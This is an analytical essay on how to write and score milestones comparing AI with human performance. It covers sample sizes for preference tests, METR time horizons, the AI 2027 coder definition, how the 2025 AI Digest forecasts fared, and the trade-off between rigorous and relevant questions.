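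$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2=\left(\frac{0.980+0.418}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 780$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The AI would have to win about 53.5% of the 780 comparisons to pass. A test with only 100 comparisons would miss a true 55% preference more than 80% of the time.

The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the size of the difference. Detecting a true preference of 60% takes about 190 comparisons, while detecting one of 52% takes about 4,900. Showing that AI is "about as good", as in the translation milestone above, also takes roughly 780 comparisons if the two are equal and the test has to rule out a win rate below 45%. With 800 independent comparisons, the AI would need to win at least 388.

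The comparisons also have to be independent. If each judge compares $m$ pairs, and two verdicts by the same judge have a correlation of $\rho$, the test needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many comparisons. With 20 pairs per judge and a correlation of only 0.05, that factor is 1.95, so 780 comparisons become about 1,500. Limiting each judge to four pairs reduces the factor to 1.15.

The 780 comparisons are enough for only one overall verdict. The organizers would need about 12,500 comparisons to reach a separate verdict for each of the 16 language directions in the illustration.

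### Existing attempts

Several groups have already tried to write measurable milestones for AI.

| Attempt | People AI is compared with | Cost or speed | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's scenarios for 2030 | Professionals in 2025 | No more than a professional's pay | A vote of the panel |
| METR's time horizon | Skilled contractors new to the project | Human time measures difficulty only | METR |
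| "Superhuman coder" in *AI 2027* | An AI company's best engineer | 30 times as fast | Mostly the company |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Depends on the benchmark | Limits on some questions | Anyone, from published results |

LEAP, the expert panel that will vote on which scenario came true, counts a capability only if AI is as reliable as the people who did the task professionally in 2025. Fixing the year is a good idea because professionals who use AI will also improve. The cost rule is less clear. AI may cost no more than the salary of a 2025 professional "using the same amount of time to attempt the task". Read literally, this means that an AI that does eight hours' work in six minutes may cost no more than six minutes' pay, which would penalize it for being fast. The intended limit is presumably the pay for the time a person would need.

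METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a way to express AI's ability in human working time. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do software tasks, and takes the average time of those who succeed. It then has an AI attempt each task six times and fits a curve for its chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

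If $h$ is an AI's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, then its 80% horizon is $h\times 4^{-1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. That is a quarter of $h$ if $\beta$ is 1 and a sixteenth if $\beta$ is 0.5. A milestone that gives a time horizon is therefore badly incomplete without the success rate.

An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work. METR's tasks are self-contained, a computer can score nearly all of them, and the people who set the times had never seen the project before. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking those people's failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a forecast of the doubling time would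 be safer to score than a forecast of the horizon. METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models, and some fell by as much as 20%.

Equal steps on the scale aren't equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting two to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

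*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, has a stricter definition. A company has a superhuman coder when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Choosing which experiments to run doesn't count as a coding task. This definition precisely specifies the human comparison, the speed and the computing budget. But "could" has the same problem as "feasible", and the company would have to time its best engineer and publish the result, which it might prefer to keep from competitors.

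The AI Digest survey mostly relied on numbers that other organizations would publish anyway. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the survey's successor, which closed in late January. Its questions run to the end of the year and cover benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", or how much AI help adds to what people can do.

### How the 2025 forecasts did

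The survey for 2025 had 421 respondents, and AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the main results from Epoch AI's analysis.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Figure given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
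| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

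The forecasters did well on benchmarks, except that they underestimated progress on Cybench. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and its reported 24% on FrontierMath helped the many people who answered later. The median revenue forecast was barely half the true figure. Forecasters expected public attention to reach about five times its starting level, but it reached only about one and a half times.

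The two largest underestimates both started from outdated information. The organizers told people that the best Cybench score was 35%, but a government test had already recorded 45%. The starting revenue figure used OpenAI's sales from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. That is still too low, but much closer. So whoever writes a milestone should check the starting point as carefully as the end point.

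Even this survey's resolutions took some judgment. The RE-Bench question specified seven tasks, but the winning score covered only five. Epoch AI's analysis first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3%, and Epoch AI later raised it to 72.6%.

One decision on four questions about risk had a larger effect. OpenAI rated its models' dangers in several categories, and forecasters estimated the chance that each rating would rise. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the rating system and dropped persuasion as a category, so the question about persuasion could not be answered. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would also resolve as ambiguous, because OpenAI now tracked those risks differently, but the final analysis scored that question "Yes".

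The median forecasts for the three scored questions were 60%, 65% and, for the weapons question, 30%. All three resolved "Yes", so the Brier score is

$$\frac{0.40^2+0.35^2+0.70^2}{3}\approx 0.26$$

That is slightly worse than saying 50% every time. If the organizers had kept to the view they held in May and dropped the weapons question, the score would have been 0.14. A rule for what to do if OpenAI changed its categories would have settled whether to drop the question before anyone knew which choice helped the forecasters.

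### Do precise questions miss the point?

People who ask when AI will beat humans usually want to know about jobs, safety or power, not the score on Cybench. Tetlock describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Rigorous questions have a clear answer by a set date, but they tend to be about small things. His example is Spanish bond yields, which are easy to look up but, taken alone, are little help in judging whether the eurozone will survive. He compares choosing questions because they are easy to score to the old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there.

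In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 made forecasts about as accurate as those of respondents who expected this later. The questions therefore did little to show which group was right about the timing. Epoch AI points out that someone who thinks benchmarks measure the wrong things can expect fast progress on them and still expect a long wait for human-level AI.

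Evidence from real work supports that suspicion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style time horizons with OpenAI data on tasks its staff give to AI. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's own work. The exact ratio is uncertain, because he estimated the horizons from a general index of AI ability and because some of the real tasks may be ones that nobody could complete. But even if the true ratio were several times smaller, the gap would still be large.

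METR has started to include tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these tasks, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. This task measures something closer to what people want to know about AI research, but the result depends on what a few employees find useful.

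Tetlock would address the trade-off by asking a cluster of precise questions, each of which gives a little evidence about the large one. To judge whether China is becoming more aggressive, for example, he would ask about naval clashes, fishing rights and military spending. He would also have people on both sides of a debate nominate questions and say beforehand how much each result should change their minds.

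Forecasters can make this exact with likelihood ratios. For each indicator $e_i$, they estimate how much more probable the result is if the large claim $H$ is true than if it is false. If the indicators are independent once we know whether $H$ is true, the odds on $H$ after all the results are

$$\frac{P(H\mid e)}{P(\text{not }H\mid e)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\prod_i\frac{P(e_i\mid H)}{P(e_i\mid \text{not }H)}$$

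Suppose someone gives a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25, that machines will be able to staff a clothes shop by 2035. They choose three indicators for 2028 and write down in advance how much each result would multiply the odds. A robot that folds clothes at shop speed would multiply them by 3, and a voice bot that matches phone bankers in a randomized trial by 1.5. If no AI-run shop has made a profit for a full year, the odds would fall slightly, multiplied by 0.8. If all three happen, the odds become $0.25\times3\times1.5\times0.8=0.9$, or a 47% chance. Writing the multipliers down first makes it harder to dismiss an indicator after seeing its result.

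The multiplication exaggerates the evidence if the indicators tend to rise together, as benchmark scores do. Brundage and Marcus's bet uses a simple count, which avoids the multiplication but gives a Nobel-worthy discovery the same weight as a legal brief without invented cases.

Researchers can measure which questions bear most on a larger one. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people about the risk that AI causes human extinction and turned their answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each result would change their minds. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites. Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test, one of the popular questions, scored 0.27% of the maximum possible. Even the best question from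 the interviews scored only 6.3%, so a cluster would need many questions to settle much. The method also took a lot of work, and eight people is a small sample.

### The price of precision

Developers can train their models specifically for a fixed test. Some respondents to the 2025 survey predicted high scores on SWE-bench Verified partly because labs were optimizing their models for it, and OpenAI later found that models had memorized some of the fixes. Keeping the questions private helps for a while, but outsiders then have to trust the organizers not to leak them and can't inspect them for mistakes.

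Replacing the questions regularly makes memorizing harder, but it also makes scores from different periods hard to compare. LiveCodeBench Pro replaces its questions this way. For LEAP's question about the benchmark's hard section, the Forecasting Research Institute treats GPT-5.2's 33% on one quarter's problems as a minimum for the final answer, even if later sets are harder. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A model that solves 20% of such problems in the long run would get at least five out of 15 about 16% of the time. Over four quarters, it would have a 51% chance of doing so at least once, and a question that counts the best score would then record at least 33%.

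METR faces the same choice. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimated horizons changed mainly because the tasks had changed. In a progress report soon afterward, METR (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of the tasks.

A forecast can become impossible to score when the measurement is too noisy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, which contains Cotra's whole range. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

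METR added much longer tasks in November, in an update whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The best models can now reportedly do tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). If that means 40 hours, progress reached the top of Cotra's range. But the January forecast was about a test that METR has since changed, and the old tasks were too easy for a reliable answer.

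Scoring AI against humans on long tasks also requires paying people to do those tasks. If each of 50 tasks takes a week, three people attempt each one, and a week's work costs $4,000, the human baseline alone costs $600,000. Cotra notes that the human times for METR's longest tasks are more often guessed than measured.

Field trials such as the one in the retail milestone are slower still. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a six-month trial could finish with a system two versions out of date. The organizers could let the company upgrade the machines during the trial, but then nobody could say which system had passed.
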